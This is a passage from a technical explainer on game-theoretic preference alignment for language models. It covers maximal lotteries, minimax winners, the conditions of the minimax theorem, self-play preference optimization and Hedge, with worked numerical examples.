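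Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that only maximal lotteries satisfy all three principles. They also prove that Condorcet consistency is not needed if the clone condition is strengthened to composition consistency, under which adding variants of one response leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. No deterministic rule satisfies both composition and population consistency. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn rater satisfies population consistency and the clone condition but not Condorcet consistency, and its guarantee in the three-group example was only 47.3%.

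Their proof used only the fraction of voters who hold each ranking, not the number of voters. Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the results to finite groups of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the argument to language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and proved that Nash learning from human feedback and its variants emulate maximal lotteries. They conclude that, unlike RLHF, these methods respect majority rule. The principles apply in full only without a KL penalty, since a penalised policy keeps some probability on responses that a Condorcet winner beats.

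How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the principles. Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options in which one beats three of the other four and has the best average win rate. The minimax winner still gives it zero probability, because it loses to the fourth by 75 to 25. Someone who cares more about typical opponents than the worst one could reasonably choose it.

### Random answers

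Language models already sample their answers, so answering by lottery is not new for them, though it may seem strange. The policy's average win rate is still little help to a user who gets $b$ in the three-group example. The lottery appears only when every fixed answer loses to some other answer (or ties decide the matter). If a question has one answer that most raters prefer to any alternative, the policy always gives that answer.

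This reply is weaker for users who want consistency. Whichever response the lottery picks, a majority of raters would have preferred a different one, and the 50% guarantee holds only on average over the draws. The reply also assumes that people value a mixture at the average of its parts, which the driving study gives reason to doubt. A developer willing to give up ten points of worst-case win rate for consistency should always answer $a$.

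### Sensitivity to small changes in the data

Small changes in win rates can cause large changes in the minimax winner. Suppose $c$'s win rate against $a$ falls from 60% to 50.1% and the other two win rates stay the same. The minimax winner then plays $a$ about 62% of the time and $c$ about 37%. If $c$'s win rate against $a$ falls another 0.2 points, to 49.9%, $a$ beats both of the others, and its probability rises from about 62% to 100%.

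The guarantee is much more stable. Suppose the estimated win rates are antisymmetric and each is within 3 points of the truth. The policy computed from them wins at least 50% against every response in the estimated table, so its true win rate against every response is at least 47%. Dudík and colleagues prove a version that doesn't need antisymmetric estimates, in which the loss is at most twice the estimation error.

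Users would still notice if the mix of answers changed after retraining. Reward-based training without a penalty has the same problem, since a tiny change in the rewards can change the top response, and it has no guarantee that limits the resulting harm.

### Strength of preference

The preference function measures how many raters prefer a response, but not how strongly. If 51% slightly prefer one answer and the other 49% find it offensive, the minimax winner still gives that answer. Fitting rewards to the same comparisons doesn't solve this, because they contain little information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

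They do contain some if people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this assumption to measure how much average utility each method can lose. Each user values every response at some utility between 0 and 1. Users choose between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in reward replaced by $\beta$ times the difference in utility. The parameter $\beta$ measures how decisive users are. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the population where this ratio is largest.

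For the minimax winner, the distortion is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 5$ it is about 2.5, so the minimax winner always achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility.

The proof starts from the guarantee that the minimax winner wins at least half the time against any policy, including the one with the highest average utility. But votes exaggerate weak preferences. At $\beta = 5$, a small utility gap shifts a user's choice probability by about 1.25 per unit of utility, while a gap of a full unit shifts it by only 0.49. Per unit of utility, people with weak preferences can therefore have up to 2.5 times as much influence as people with strong ones, and the highest average utility can exceed the minimax winner's by at most the same factor.

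No other method can guarantee a smaller loss when each user supplies only one comparison and there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every pair of responses ties. For example, suppose $\beta = 5$ and about a fifth of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special response then gets half the votes against any other response, although its average utility is about 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08. Because every pair ties, the comparisons can't be used to tell which response is special.

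RLHF without a KL penalty does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the minimax winner's. When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy, the minimax winner's bound stays the same, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well, but it fits the few comparisons between the two responses that the policy can realistically choose poorly and ranks those two in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Developers often sample them from a model similar to the reference policy, so the exponential result may overstate the practical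 difference.

More detailed data might also reduce the loss. With several comparisons per user, a more sophisticated method could look for patterns in each person's choices. Gölz and colleagues rule out an improvement only for methods that give little probability to a response that loses to every other response. Both Borda and the minimax winner meet that condition. Another option is to ask people directly how strongly they feel.

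The guarantee also weakens as users become more decisive, and it disappears for the three groups of raters, who follow their rankings without error. Suppose each rater values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.5 and a third at 0. Always answering $b$, which the reward model scores highest, gives an average utility of 0.55, and the minimax winner gives 0.50. But if the utilities of the group that ranks $b$ first are halved, which leaves the votes unchanged, $b$'s average falls to 0.38 and the minimax winner's to 0.44.

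## What the minimax theorem guarantees, and when its conditions fail

The minimax winner's guarantee of at least 50% against every rival comes from the minimax theorem, whose conditions hold when both players can mix freely over a finite list of responses. The conditions can fail if the players must give fixed answers, if answers can be any length, or if a policy has to fit into the weights of a single neural network.

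### The inequality and the theorem

The rule that choosing second never hurts has a short proof. For any learner's policy $\pi$ and any comparator's policy $\pi'$,

$$\min_{\nu} P(\pi \text{ beats } \nu) \;\le\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') \;\le\; \max_{\mu} P(\mu \text{ beats } \pi').$$

The left side is the learner's worst-case payoff with $\pi$, and the right side is its payoff from the best reply to $\pi'$. The inequality holds for every pair, including the $\pi$ that maximizes the left side and the $\pi'$ that minimizes the right, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. The argument needs no conditions, though we must write suprema and infima when no policy attains the maximum or minimum.

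Von Neumann's theorem turns the inequality into an equality for finite games. If $A$ is any finite table of payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' mixed strategies, then

$$\max_{p}\min_{q} \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j \;=\; \min_{q}\max_{p} \sum_{i,j} p_i A_{ij} q_j.$$

Maurice Sion extended it in 1958 to much more general games. A simplified version of his theorem has three conditions:

- Both strategy sets are convex, which means that they contain every mixture of their members.
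- Both sets are compact. For sets of probabilities or network weights, this means that they are bounded and include their own limits.
- The payoff is continuous, concave in the learner's choice and convex in the comparator's. A mixture by either player then does at least as well, for that player, as the average of its parts.

Sion's full theorem has weaker conditions. Only one of the sets has to be compact, and a mixture only has to do at least as well as the worse of its two parts.

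Win rates are linear in each policy, so they meet the last condition. The condition is more general than linearity, which matters if people don't judge a mixture by the average of its parts, and the driving study suggests that they may not. If mixtures always did at least as well as the average of their parts, Sion's theorem would still apply, because antisymmetry gives the comparator the same advantage. A rater who dislikes inconsistency so much that a mixture seems worse than either of its parts would violate the condition.

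For preference games over a finite list of responses, there is a short proof. Suppose no policy won at least half the time against every response. Each policy has a list of win rates, one for each response, and these lists form a convex and compact set. By assumption, this set does not touch the set of lists in which every entry is at least 1/2. A flat boundary must then separate the two sets. In this case, the boundary amounts to a set of non-negative weights on the responses, adding up to 1, such that every policy's weighted average win rate is below 1/2. But these weights are themselves a policy, which the comparator could play, and every policy would win less than half the time against it. That is impossible, because the policy ties with itself. (Self-play gives a different proof, which also constructs the winner.)

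### Existence, equality and the value of one half

The common summary of the theorem, that the game has a solution that wins half the time, combines three claims that need different assumptions.

The player who commits first has a best policy under weak assumptions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, prove that compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff are enough. A policy's worst-case win rate is then a continuous function of the policy, and a continuous function on a compact set always reaches its maximum. This argument doesn't require mixed strategies. Swamy and colleagues cite Sion's theorem for the existence of the minimax winner, which they define as a pair of policies, one solving the max-min problem and the other the min-max problem. Each policy would exist without the theorem, but the theorem is needed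 to show that the pair is an equilibrium.

The two values can differ even when both problems have solutions. In an example from Jin and colleagues, each player picks a number and the payoff is $\sin(x+y)$. Whoever moves second can choose the sum, so the maximising player gets 1 if it moves second and −1 if it moves first. If both numbers must lie between 0 and $2\pi$, the sets are convex and compact and the payoff is continuous, but the payoff is neither concave in the maximising player's number nor convex in the minimising player's.

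The value of 1/2 comes from antisymmetry, provided both players choose from the same policy class. Swapping the players' roles gives

$$\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') = 1 - \max_{\pi'}\min_{\pi} P(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi).$$

If $v$ is the max-min value, the min-max value is therefore $1 - v$. The two values are equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides, whether or not the theorem applies. When the theorem applies, they are equal, so $v = 1 - v$ and $v = 1/2$.

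If the learner and comparator have different policy classes, the maximin and minimax values can be equal without being one half. In the three-group example, suppose the learner can only mix $a$ and $b$, while the comparator can use all three responses. The theorem's conditions still hold. The learner's best policy plays $a$ 80% of the time and $b$ 20%, and wins 47% of the time in the worst case. The comparator can hold it to 47% by playing $a$ 70% of the time and $c$ 30%. The order in which they commit doesn't matter, but the learner can't guarantee winning half the time. The same could happen to a small language model facing a larger one.

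### What equality provides

When the common value is 1/2, any policy $\pi^*$ that solves the max-min problem satisfies

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi^*) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi') \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \pi'.$$

The right-hand inequality is the guarantee against every rival. The left-hand one follows by antisymmetry, and together they make $\pi^*$ a best response to itself. One policy can therefore act as both players, which lets Swamy and colleagues train a single model. Equality also means that a developer who publishes a model before its rivals respond is at no disadvantage, as long as the rivals come from the same policy class.

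Equality also gives a way to check an answer. The duality gap of a pair of policies is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\pi') = \max_{\mu} P(\mu \text{ beats } \pi') - \min_{\nu} P(\pi \text{ beats } \nu).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits it into each player's shortfall from the value of the game, so a gap of 2 points means neither player is more than 2 points short. If both players use the same policy, the gap is twice the distance between 1/2 and that policy's worst-case win rate. In the three-group example, the gap is 20 points for always answering $a$, 6.7 points for playing each response a third of the time, and zero for the minimax winner.

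We can compute the gap from the best reply to each policy, without knowing the solution. Nobody can search through every reply to a large model, so researchers train an adversary instead. Ding did this for two-player Atari games, training new opponents to exploit each finished policy. The adversary may miss the best reply, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on the true gap.

If the max-min and min-max values differ, no pair of policies has a gap smaller than the difference. A persistent gap in training could therefore mean that the algorithm hasn't converged or that no equilibrium exists.

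### Deterministic answers

If both players must always give the same response to a given prompt, the set of choices is finite. This set is compact, so a best first move exists, but it isn't convex, which is why the two values could differ in the three-group example (40% and 60%).

For any cycle made from three such groups, the gap can be calculated from the group sizes. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the win rates in terms of these sizes, and in its table each response's worst-case win rate equals the share of raters who rank it first. The best fixed response is therefore the favourite of the largest group. With three equal groups, the values are 33% and 67%, the largest difference such a cycle can produce.

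Without ties, this failure occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem that also covers ties: a symmetric zero-sum game has no pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when every option loses to some other option, a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors.

Randomising helps the learner only if the comparator can't see which response was drawn. In the minimax game, the comparator's policy can depend on the learner's probabilities but not on the draw. In Pásztor and colleagues' game, a Leader draws a response and a Follower sees it before answering. Without a KL penalty, the Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower can pick the most damaging reply to each response. In the three-group example, the Leader should always answer $a$, which wins 40% of the time.

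This result resembles the one for deterministic policies, but the minimax theorem holds here because the payoff is linear in the Leader's probabilities and in the Follower's rule for replying, and both strategy sets are convex and compact. The Leader therefore gets 40% whichever player announces its strategy first. The game is no longer symmetric, because only the Follower's strategies can depend on the response.

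The more realistic version depends on how the response is used. The minimax game fits a rater who compares two independently generated answers. A user who asks a second model to improve an answer is closer to the Leader and Follower game, and Pásztor and colleagues designed their method for this use. In their experiments, the Follower consistently beat models trained by RLHF and by Nash learning, while the Leader did about as well as the Nash model. Other methods assign the roles differently. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes one in which the language model leads and a reward model follows.

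### A judge that always prefers the longer answer

Now suppose both players can mix freely, answers can be any length, and the judge always prefers the longer one. For any policy the learner chooses, even one that spreads its probability over infinitely many lengths, the chance that its answer exceeds $n$ words shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A comparator can therefore win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by writing a long enough answer. So the max-min value is 0, and by antisymmetry the min-max value is 1.

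Suppose answers can be any length and the longer one always wins. Then no policy wins at least half the time against every rival. Choosing the policy with the best worst case doesn't help, because a rival with long enough answers can push any policy's win rate arbitrarily close to 0. The set of policies is convex and the win rate is linear in each policy, but the minimax theorem doesn't apply because the set isn't compact. A sequence of policies can move to longer and longer answers without approaching any policy in the set.

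This is the game "guess the larger number", in which two players each write down a whole number and the larger one wins. If we list one player's numbers down the side of a table and the other's along the top, in increasing order, the wins fill one infinite triangle and the losses the other. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) show in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* that, for a broad class of win-or-lose games, the max-min and min-max values agree in a game, and in every smaller game that leaves out some of its options, exactly when the table contains no infinite triangle of this kind. Their theorem assumes that the pattern of wins and losses isn't too complex (technically, that it has finite VC dimension), and it doesn't cover payoffs such as a 65% win rate. But it does show that an infinite set of responses doesn't by itself make the two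 values differ.

Hanneke and colleagues also give a game in which the two values are equal but no optimal strategy exists. Alice picks a whole number, and Bob wins only if he guesses it. Alice can win with probability at least $1 - 1/N$ by choosing uniformly at random from the first $N$ numbers, so she can get as close to certainty as she likes, but no strategy guarantees a win.

The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose that any longer answer beats an $n$-word answer with probability $1/2 + 1/(2n)$, so the advantage of being longer shrinks as answers grow. A 100-word answer then wins at least 49.5% of the time against any other answer, and a 1,000-word answer at least 49.95%. The maximin and minimax values are both 1/2, but every policy loses slightly to some longer answer. This would hardly matter in practice, because a developer could settle for 49.95%.

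A length cap restores the winner in both games. With a cap of 1,000 words, the number of possible responses is finite, so von Neumann's theorem applies, and the winner always writes 1,000 words. Real language models have such a cap, so the conditions on the response set hold in practice. But for the judge that always prefers the longer response, the winner depends on the cap. If the developer raises the cap by one word, the old winner's worst-case win rate falls from 50% to 0. The theorem also does not protect against a bad judge, since a policy that always writes as much as it can is a minimax winner under these preferences.

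### Policies inside a neural network

For a language model, the policy class is the set of policies its network can produce as its weights vary. This set need not contain mixtures of its members. Averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't average their policies.

A toy model with a single weight $\theta$, restricted to between −5 and 5, shows the problem. It gives the responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $1$ and $e^{-\theta}$. At $\theta = 5$ it almost always answers $a$, and at $\theta = -5$ it almost always answers $c$. A half-and-half mixture of these two policies would answer $a$ and $c$ equally often and almost never answer $b$. No single value of $\theta$ produces that mixture, because $a$ and $c$ are equally likely only at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses have probability 1/3.

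If both players in the three-group example use this model, the weight has a convex and compact range and the win rate is continuous, so a best first move exists. A numerical search finds it at $\theta \approx -0.2$, where the worst-case win rate is about 48.4%, against a comparator with $\theta \approx 1.1$. The min-max value is about 51.6%, so the two values differ even though every policy here is random. Randomness alone therefore doesn't satisfy the theorem, because the players also need access to the right mixtures.

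Unbounded weights cause a second, milder problem. A network that assigns probabilities in this way gives every response some chance. If one response beats all the others, the network can get as close as we like to always giving it, but can never do so exactly. Both values are 1/2, but no policy attains them, as with the judge whose preference for length fades. Bounding the weights makes the set of policies compact but leaves a small gap.

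Researchers disagree about how much the loss of an equilibrium matters. Jin and colleagues argue that many machine learning problems have a natural order of moves. In adversarial training, for example, the developer picks a classifier and an attacker then looks for inputs that fool it. On this view, the right goal is the first mover's best policy, which exists without the theorem. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, accept this for some settings but consider the theorem fundamental to what counts as a solution in many others. For a developer who releases a model and then faces rivals, the first mover's policy seems sensible either way. In the toy model, it is still the best available. But the developer loses the 50% guarantee and can no longer use a zero gap as proof of success.

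### Sampling from stored checkpoints

A developer can restore the missing mixtures by keeping several versions of the model and drawing one at random for each response. In the toy model, drawing $\theta = 5$ about 30% of the time, $\theta = 0$ about 59% and $\theta = -5$ about 10% reproduces the minimax winner's probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

If players can choose their parameters at random, compact parameter sets and continuous payoffs guarantee an equilibrium. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) applies a theorem that Irving Glicksberg published in 1952 to show this. The expected win rate is linear in each player's probability distribution over weights, even if it depends on the weights themselves in a complicated way. If preferences are antisymmetric and both players choose weights for the same network, the value is 1/2.

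The draw has to happen once per response. Suppose one checkpoint always writes "Yes, definitely" and another always writes "No, never". If the system drew a new checkpoint for every word, it could produce "Yes, never", which neither checkpoint would write. A single model that imitates the mixture has to keep track of which checkpoint probably wrote the text so far. If checkpoint $k$ has probability $\lambda_k$, the correct probability of the next token $t$ after a partial response $s$ is

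$$\pi(t \mid s) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, \pi_k(s)\, \pi_k(t \mid s)}{\sum_k \lambda_k\, \pi_k(s)},$$

where $\pi_k(s)$ is the probability that checkpoint $k$ writes $s$. Swamy and colleagues use the same idea when they replace a distribution over policies with a single policy by averaging the probabilities of whole responses. They can always do this because they assume a convex policy class. For a real network, the formula defines a policy that may not correspond to any choice of weights.

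Ding points out that in games with several steps, the payoff is generally not linear in the probabilities a player uses at each step, so the argument for a simple table doesn't carry over directly. The maximin and minimax values still agree in the two-player zero-sum games of this kind that he studies. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they can fail in one description of a game and hold in another. For language models, the useful description of a policy is the probability it gives each whole response.

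The main drawback of keeping checkpoints is the storage they need. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred checkpoints need 1.6 terabytes. Only one of them runs for each response, but a server has to keep them all in fast memory or load them on demand. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the storage and inference requirements as prohibitive, and for that reason develops a method whose last iterate converges. Storing three checkpoints would be practical, but we can't tell in advance from a training run which three to keep.

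### An approximate theorem for large networks

Gidel and colleagues asked whether a single network could replace a mixture of networks. They wanted to explain the success of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Game theory seemed to require mixtures of networks, but practitioners got good results by training a single pair.

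They first allow each player to mix its networks. Sion's theorem then gives the game a value, provided the payoff is well behaved as a function of what the networks compute, even if it isn't as a function of their weights. Win rates meet this condition. Next, they show that a finite mixture comes within $\epsilon$ of that value. Their bound on its size grows in proportion to the number of parameters and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to $1/\epsilon^2$. For a billion parameters and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound exceeds a trillion networks, although they expect the number in practice to be small. Finally, they prove that one wider network can closely imitate a mixture of smaller ones. It takes a random number as input, and different ranges of that number can activate different sub-networks, so the input replaces the coin flip that picks a network from the mixture.

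The resulting theorem guarantees a pair of large networks that no smaller network can beat by more than $\epsilon$, plus an error that shrinks as the permitted weights grow. If the large networks have $p$ parameters and the bound on each weight is $R$, the guarantee covers rivals with up to

$$p_\epsilon = C\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{\log(R\sqrt{p}/\epsilon)}}$$

parameters, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game.

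The square root makes this a weak guarantee. With $p = 8$ billion, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $R = 100$, the formula gives about 1,000 parameters, ignoring the constant. A rival the same size as the learner could still win by much more than $\epsilon$. The theorem also covers only simple networks that turn one random number into an output, whereas a language model draws a new token at every step. For language models, the useful part is the idea that large networks can imitate mixtures of smaller ones. This may even be easier for language models, since the first few tokens of a response are random and can determine which smaller network to imitate for the rest.

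Gidel and colleagues tested a single pair of networks on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide equal armies among several battlefields to win as many as they can. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to randomise. Their version of the game was smooth, with three battlefields, and each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. To estimate how exploitable a network was, they sampled 5,000 of its divisions and searched for the best reply. The advantage of that reply, averaged over 40 training runs, shrank during training. The trained network learned to avoid splitting its army evenly or putting everything on one battlefield, both of which are easy to exploit. So a single network can learn a useful mixed strategy, at least in a small game.

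*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) points out that the theorem does not provide a training method guaranteed to find the pair. Work since the theorem has concentrated on this problem. In a hidden convex-concave game, the payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, but the players control only the weights. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, the outputs settle near the game's solution or converge to it when both players follow the gradient of their own payoff.

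*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves a stronger result for two-layer networks. If the players take turns updating, start from suitable random weights and have wide enough networks, they come as close to an equilibrium as desired with high probability. Taking turns matters because simultaneous updates can diverge even in these games.

Two of their assumptions limit what this means for preference training. First, the width they require grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the input dimension. For 10,000 examples and an input dimension of 10,000, that is on the order of 100 million units, ignoring constants. Second, they assume that each player's part of the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A plain win rate is linear and has no curvature, so their guarantee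 doesn't cover it unless the developer adds a penalty that supplies some.

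## Self-play: computing a minimax winner with one policy

A language model has far too many possible responses for developers to compute the minimax winner with a linear program, so they have to approximate it through training. Self-play does this by having a single policy compete against its own current version. The average of all the versions from the training run is guaranteed to approach the minimax winner, but the latest version may never converge.

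### Training two policies against each other

The older method trains the learner and the comparator as separate policies. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) describes a version called Sparring. Two copies of a learning algorithm each pick an option, and a judge compares the options. The copy that picked the winner receives a 1 and the other a 0, and each updates by treating its number as an ordinary reward.

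Dudík and colleagues ran two copies of an algorithm that keeps a weight for every policy in the class, which is impractical when the class is large. They also designed two methods that avoid keeping these weights by repeatedly training a classifier. But with ten options per query, the simpler method's worst-case bound is on the order of 10 billion training runs to get within 5 percentage points of a 50% guarantee, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

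Swamy and colleagues point out two further problems with using neural networks. Both models have to fit in memory, and networks that train against each other are notoriously unstable.

They then show that the second policy is unnecessary. Suppose the learner and the comparator start with the same policy and use the same update rule. Each scores a response by its win rate against the other. Since their policies are the same, their scores are too, so they make the same update and remain identical in every round. (If the rule uses random numbers, they have to share them.) One policy playing against itself therefore produces the same sequence of policies as the two copies would.

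Using one policy in self-play saves the memory a second model would need and avoids the problem of two networks drifting apart because of separate sampling noise. It can't remove any instability that two identical copies would share.

### One round of SPO

Swamy and colleagues call their algorithm Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). For a language model, one round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
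2. The judge compares the responses with one another. Each response's score is its average win rate against the others.
3. The update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The next round starts from the updated policy.

The algorithm returns the average policy, which picks one of the versions at random and answers with it. Most later self-play methods for language models follow the same loop, according to *RSPO* (2025), though some add a KL penalty.

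Comparing responses in pairs takes more evaluations than scoring them with a reward model. Eight responses make 28 pairs, whereas a reward model would score each response once. Human raters are also too slow to judge new responses after every update. Swamy and colleagues show that the policy can stay fixed while a batch of comparisons is collected, provided the batch is smaller than roughly the square root of the number of rounds. A run of 10,000 rounds would allow batches of about 100.

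The scores work like those from a reward model that changes with the policy, whereas in standard RLHF a response keeps the same score however common it becomes. In the three-group example, $c$ scores 60% when the policy always answers $a$, but 25% when it always answers $b$.

Not every update rule that favours high scores works in step 3. If the policy switches to its best response in every round, it cycles from $a$ to $c$ to $b$ and back to $a$ forever. The average policy then plays each response a third of the time, and its worst-case win rate stays at 46.7%.

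To rule this out, SPO requires a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the actual sequence of policies against the same opponents:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \text{ beats } \pi_t).$$

An algorithm has no regret if $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the opponents do. The jumping rule does not meet this definition. It scores 50% against itself in every round, but always answering $b$ would have averaged 53.3% against the same opponents, so its regret stays at 3.3 points per round.

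### The guarantee in four lines

Let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ be the successive versions of the policy, $\bar\pi$ their average and $\pi$ any rival. Then:

1. $P(\pi_t \text{ beats } \pi_t) = \tfrac12$ in every round, by antisymmetry.
2. $\dfrac1T\displaystyle\sum_{t} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi_t) \le \tfrac12 + \dfrac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$, by the definition of regret. With a no-regret algorithm, the last term goes to zero.
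3. $P(\pi \text{ beats } \bar\pi) \le \tfrac12 + \dfrac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$, by linearity, because the win rate against an average of policies is the average of the win rates.
4. $P(\bar\pi \text{ beats } \pi) \ge \tfrac12 - \dfrac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$, by antisymmetry again.

So the average policy's worst-case win rate falls below 50% by at most the regret per round. For the jumping rule, it falls below by exactly that amount, 3.3 percentage points, to 46.7%.

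*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also derives the first line directly from antisymmetry. With a real judge, the line holds only if we average out position bias, which can otherwise let a policy beat an exact copy of itself. The proof also needs a single criterion, because a policy's win rate on its worst criterion is neither linear nor antisymmetric.

### The theorem as a conclusion

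The four lines prove that the game has a solution and that its value is 1/2, without assuming either. The average policies guarantee win rates as close to 1/2 as we like, and no policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because it only ties with a copy of itself. The max-min value is therefore 1/2. By antisymmetry, the min-max value is 1 minus that, also 1/2. If the policy class is compact, a subsequence of the average policies converges to a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival.

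The self-play argument therefore needs the conditions of the minimax theorem but doesn't assume the theorem itself. Line 3 uses linearity, and convexity ensures that the average policy is in the class. Line 2 needs a no-regret algorithm, which exists when the players can mix freely over a finite list of responses.

The proof can fail without these conditions, as it does for the judge that always prefers the longer answer. Lines 1, 3 and 4 still hold when answers can be any length. But after any amount of training, some fixed answer is long enough to beat almost everything the earlier policies produced. That answer would have averaged nearly 100% where the policy averaged 50%, so every algorithm has a regret of about half a point per round on the 0-to-1 scale, and none is no-regret for this game.

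The same approach works for games that aren't antisymmetric, with two no-regret learners instead of one. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) uses it to prove a version of Sion's theorem.

Swamy and colleagues state that the average policy is a $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner, which seems to be twice the error in line 4. Their approximation error is the duality gap, which counts the average policy's shortfall once for each player. They also measure preferences from −1 to 1, which makes every difference twice as large as it is in win rates. If the regret per round is 0.02 on their scale, the duality gap is at most 0.04, or 0.02 in win rates. The shortfall is half the gap, so the average policy wins at least 49% of the time against any rival.

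Second, they cite Sion's theorem for the existence of a minimax winner, then use this to show that in some minimax winner both players use the same policy. To bound the gap, they add the two players' regrets and use the fact that the payoffs sum to zero in every round. This calculation doesn't use either of the earlier results.

### How many rounds Hedge needs

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, is a simple no-regret algorithm for a finite list of responses. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

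$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the policy moves. *Online Learning* gives a general regret bound for this rule. Applied to win rates, it limits how much a rival that always answers $y$ can gain in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(P(y \text{ beats } \pi_t) - \tfrac12\right) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\pi_1(y))}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

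The first term depends on how likely $y$ was under the initial policy, so the guarantee takes longer to cover very unlikely responses than common ones. The second term grows with the step size.

If all $n$ responses start out equally likely and we choose the best step size for a run of $T$ rounds, the average policy falls short of 50% by at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. Guaranteeing 49% takes about 5,500 rounds for three responses and about 5.8 million for the $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But each round would have to update all $10^{500}$ probabilities.

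In the theoretical version of SPO, a separate copy of Hedge therefore chooses the next token after each possible partial response. The bound for this version grows in proportion to response length. With responses of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, guaranteeing 49% takes about 4.6 billion rounds. There are also far too many partial responses to keep a copy of Hedge for each.

These figures assume the algorithm sees every response's exact win rate. Swamy and colleagues extend the guarantee to a judge who gives only one comparison per round, between two responses drawn from the current policy. The algorithm divides each result by the probability of drawing that response, so rare responses get enough weight. The error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, but it now depends on the number of responses rather than only on its logarithm.

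In practice, SPO replaces Hedge with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. Swamy and colleagues justify this by noting that such algorithms approximate the same kind of update. The approximation has no regret bound for a neural network, so the four-line proof motivates this version of SPO but does not guarantee that it finds a minimax winner.

### Hedge on the three-group example

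The policy starts with equal probabilities, and the step size is 1. Against this policy, $a$ wins 51.7% of the time, $b$ 53.3% and $c$ 45%. These are the Borda scores, so the first step favours $b$, as a reward model would. The new probabilities are about 0.339 for $a$, 0.344 for $b$ and 0.317 for $c$.

In the second round, the win rates against the new policy are 52.0%, 52.8% and 44.8%, so the probabilities become 0.345, 0.354 and 0.301. By the fourth round, $c$ is rare enough that $a$ has the highest win rate, and from then on its probability grows fastest.

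| Rounds completed | Current policy ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Average so far ($a$, $b$, $c$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54%, 31%, 15% | 41%, 36%, 23% |
| 32 | 70%, 12%, 18% | 52%, 28%, 19% |
| 48 | 57%, 7%, 36% | 57%, 22%, 21% |
| 64 | 34%, 14%, 52% | 54%, 19%, 27% |
| 80 | 31%, 40%, 29% | 49%, 20%, 31% |
| Minimax winner | 50%, 20%, 30% | 50%, 20%, 30% |

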